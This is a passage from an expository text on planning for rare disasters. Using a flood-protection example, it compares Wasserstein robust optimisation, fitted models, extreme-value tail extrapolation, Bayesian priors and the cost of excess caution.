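The last three sets lead to protection only because the planner has listed the disaster as a possible outcome. Otherwise, every distribution in them would also give it zero probability.

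### Wasserstein sets and near misses

A Wasserstein set contains all distributions reachable from the empirical distribution by moving outcomes by at most ε on average. These distributions can assign probability to values that are not in the sample, provided those values are allowed outcomes and the radius ε is large enough.

How large ε must be depends on how the planner measures distance. Suppose the record contains only losses, all of them zero. Moving a probability p from a loss of 0 to a loss of 10,000 is a distance of 10,000p, so the worst-case expected loss within distance ε is ε. The planner buys protection if ε is above 5.

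Now suppose that the disaster is a flood, which happens when a river rises above 5 metres, and that the planner has recorded river levels. If the highest level so far is 4 metres, moving a little probability up by 1 metre gives a flood some chance of happening. A radius, or average move, of just over half a millimetre allows a flood probability of more than 1 in 2,000, which justifies protection. If the highest level were 4.9 metres, a tenth of that radius would be enough. This method can therefore use near misses, which SAA ignores because they caused no damage.

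Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that such problems are often not much harder to solve than SAA. They also give a radius for which the worst-case cost exceeds the decision's true expected cost with a chosen confidence. The guarantee requires a light tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are at least exponentially rare, and this is an assumption about what the record does not show. The radius shrinks slowly when there are many uncertain quantities; with ten, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many observations.

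Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn acknowledge that this radius is too conservative in practice, and recommend choosing a smaller one by bootstrapping or cross-validation. These methods are sensible for ordinary sampling error, but neither can detect an event that is missing from the data. If the record contains no floods, cross-validation therefore favours a radius too small to make protection the optimal decision.

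A larger radius ε can leave the decision unchanged. For convex costs and unlimited outcomes, the worst-case cost over a Wasserstein set is the sample-average cost plus ε times the steepest slope of the cost. For a newsvendor whose shortages cost more than leftovers, that slope is s at every stock level, so the worst-case adjustment adds εs to the cost of every order quantity and the seller orders what SAA recommends.

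### Fitting a model first

Another approach is to assume a family of distributions, estimate its parameters from the data, and choose the best decision for the fitted distribution. If a newsvendor assumes that demand is exponential, the fitted distribution has the same mean as the sample, and the stock is that mean times ln(1/(1 − q)). All the observations then help determine the stock, even when the critical quantile q is far out in the tail.

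If the assumption is correct, the expected relative regret is about ln(1/(1 − q))/(2n) in large samples. At q = 0.9, the seller needs 23 observations for a relative regret of 5%, compared with 39 for SAA. At q = 0.999, the seller needs 69 instead of 1,446.

If the assumption is wrong, more data will not correct the decision. When demand is uniform between 10 and 40, fitting the exponential model to unlimited data leads to a stock of 57.6 units, although demand never exceeds 40. The resulting cost is 32.6 per period, compared with an average of 16.4 for SAA with only ten observations.

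Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that this reversal is general for smooth problems. They compare three methods:

- "Estimate-then-optimise" fits the model by maximum likelihood and then chooses the best decision for it.
- "Integrated estimation-optimisation" picks the parameters whose recommended decision would have had the lowest average cost on the past data.
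- SAA uses no model.

When the model family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks like 1/n. In large samples, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret, followed by the integrated method and then SAA, though ties are possible. This ranking holds for the whole distribution of regret, so estimate-then-optimise is the least likely to exceed any given level of regret. It does best because maximum likelihood estimates the parameters as precisely as any regular estimator can in large samples.

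When the family does not contain the true distribution, SAA's regret still goes to zero, but the regret of estimate-then-optimise and the integrated method can stay above zero. The limit for estimate-then-optimise is at least as high as for the integrated method. In the exponential example, the integrated method picks the mean that makes the recommended stock equal to the sample quantile, so it gives the same order as SAA in both cases.

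These results are compatible with Lam's theorem because a fitted model is not a correction that turns into SAA as its strength is reduced. Elmachtoub and colleagues also saw similar patterns in newsvendor and portfolio experiments with smaller samples. A slightly wrong model can still be better than SAA in a small sample if its permanent error is smaller than SAA's sampling error.

### Extrapolating the tail

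A planner who distrusts any model for the whole distribution can fit one to the tail alone. Extreme-value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that the excess is greater than y is then

(1 + a·y/w)^(−1/a).

The scale w measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape a determines how quickly the tail thins out. The tail follows a power law if a > 0, is exponential if a = 0, and has a fixed upper limit if a < 0.

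Suppose the river rose above 2 metres in 25 of the 500 periods, by an average of 0.5 metres. The chance of a flood is the 5% chance that the river passes 2 metres, multiplied by the chance that the excess is more than 3 metres when it does. The table shows four tails with the same average excess.

| Shape a | Chance of a flood per period | Expected loss without protection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
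| 0 | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.051% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.089% | 8.9 |

Protection costs 5, so it pays only if a is about 0.2 or more. With 25 observations above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is also about 0.2, so the data cannot reliably distinguish a river that never reaches 5 metres from one whose floods are worth insuring against. Choi and colleagues' 2026 method of scaling up a decision, covered earlier, depends on a similar assumption about the tail.

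A tail model also needs data that vary in severity. It cannot be fitted to a record of 500 "no loss" entries. If a flood could also come from a dam failure, ordinary river levels contain no information about that risk.

### Priors and imaginary observations

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior over p and updates it with the data. A convenient family of priors (the beta distributions) works like extra observations. If the prior is worth a imaginary disasters in m imaginary periods, the estimate after n real periods with j disasters is

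(a + j)/(m + n).

For a choice that affects only the current period, only this average matters. After 500 periods without a disaster, the planner buys protection if a/(m + 500) is above 1/2,000. When m is small compared with 500, this requires a to be above about 0.25, or a quarter of an imaginary disaster.

| Imaginary disasters and periods | Estimate of p after 500 clean periods | Expected loss without protection | Decision |
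|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (all values of p equally likely) | 0.199% | 19.9 | Protect |
| 0.5 in 1 (Jeffreys' prior) | 0.100% | 10.0 | Protect |
| 0.1 in 1 | 0.020% | 2.0 | Go without |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.067% | 6.7 | Protect |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010% | 1.0 | Go without |

The first two priors are common choices when people want to assume as little as possible, but here using either one is enough to make protection the better choice. The third has an average probability of 10%, a hundred times that of the fourth, and still leads to going without protection. It gives most of its weight to values of p very close to zero, so a clean record lowers the estimate sharply.

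Lam shows that in large samples a smooth Bayesian method performs like an ordinary fitted model, because the data eventually outweigh the prior. For a rare event this can take a long time. If disasters occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a planner with the last prior in the table needs about 8,000 periods of data before the estimate is high enough to justify protection.

Data from elsewhere can replace guesswork about the prior. If 40 similar sites each have 500 periods of records and together suffered 18 disasters, the pooled frequency is 0.09%, and going without protection costs 9 per period. The planner has to judge whether the sites really are similar. The planner could also combine the local and pooled frequencies, giving the local one more weight as the local record grows.

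Adding hypothetical scenarios to the sample has the same effect as a prior. A planner who adds one disaster to the 500 clean periods gives it a probability of 1 in 501 and an expected loss of 20, and so buys protection at a price of 5. An equally weighted scenario is easy to explain, but its weight does not depend on how likely the event is. At the same price, this planner would buy protection against any imagined event that costs more than 2,505. Importance sampling avoids arbitrary weights, but only if a model supplies the true probabilities.

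### The cost of too much caution

Protection also causes regret when the event is rarer than feared. If p = 0.0001, going unprotected costs 1 per period on average, so protection wastes 4. If p = 0.001, going unprotected wastes 5. A planner who is sure that p is one of these two values should buy protection if the higher one has a probability of more than 44%.

The clean record hardly changes this. A sample of 500 periods without a disaster is 61% likely under the higher value and 95% likely under the lower one. A planner who thought the higher value more than 56% likely before seeing the data should still buy protection. The record changes the decision only for planners whose initial probability was between 44% and 56%.

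Minimising the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case cost can make DRO less cautious. Besbes and colleagues use this criterion in their analysis of shifts. Suppose p could be anything from zero to an upper bound. The regret of protecting is at most 5, when p is zero, and the regret of going without is at most 10,000 times the upper bound, minus 5. Going without is therefore better once the bound falls below 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 2,000. With the 95% bound, this takes 2,995 clean periods instead of 5,990.

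Caution becomes much more expensive when the planner can imagine many disasters. Suppose there are 1,000, at most one of which can happen in any period, and none has happened in 500 periods. Any one of them could have a probability of up to 0.6% per period, which would justify protecting against it. But they cannot all be that likely, because the record also limits their total probability to about 0.6%. Protecting against all of them costs 5,000 per period and prevents an expected loss of at most about 60.

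DRO with a likelihood set accounts for the shared limit, but it leads the planner to protect against either every disaster or none. If even one disaster is left unprotected, the worst distribution puts the whole 0.6% on it. With 11 disasters, full protection costs 55, which is less than the unrounded worst-case loss of 59.7, so the planner protects against all of them. With 12, full protection costs 60, so the planner protects against none.

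A rough ranking of the dangers leads to a better plan than either extreme. Suppose an engineer judges that three of the 1,000 disasters have a probability of 0.1% each and that the other 997 share another 0.3%. Protecting against the three costs 15 per period and prevents an expected loss of 30. Protecting against the rest would prevent the same expected loss but cost 4,985.
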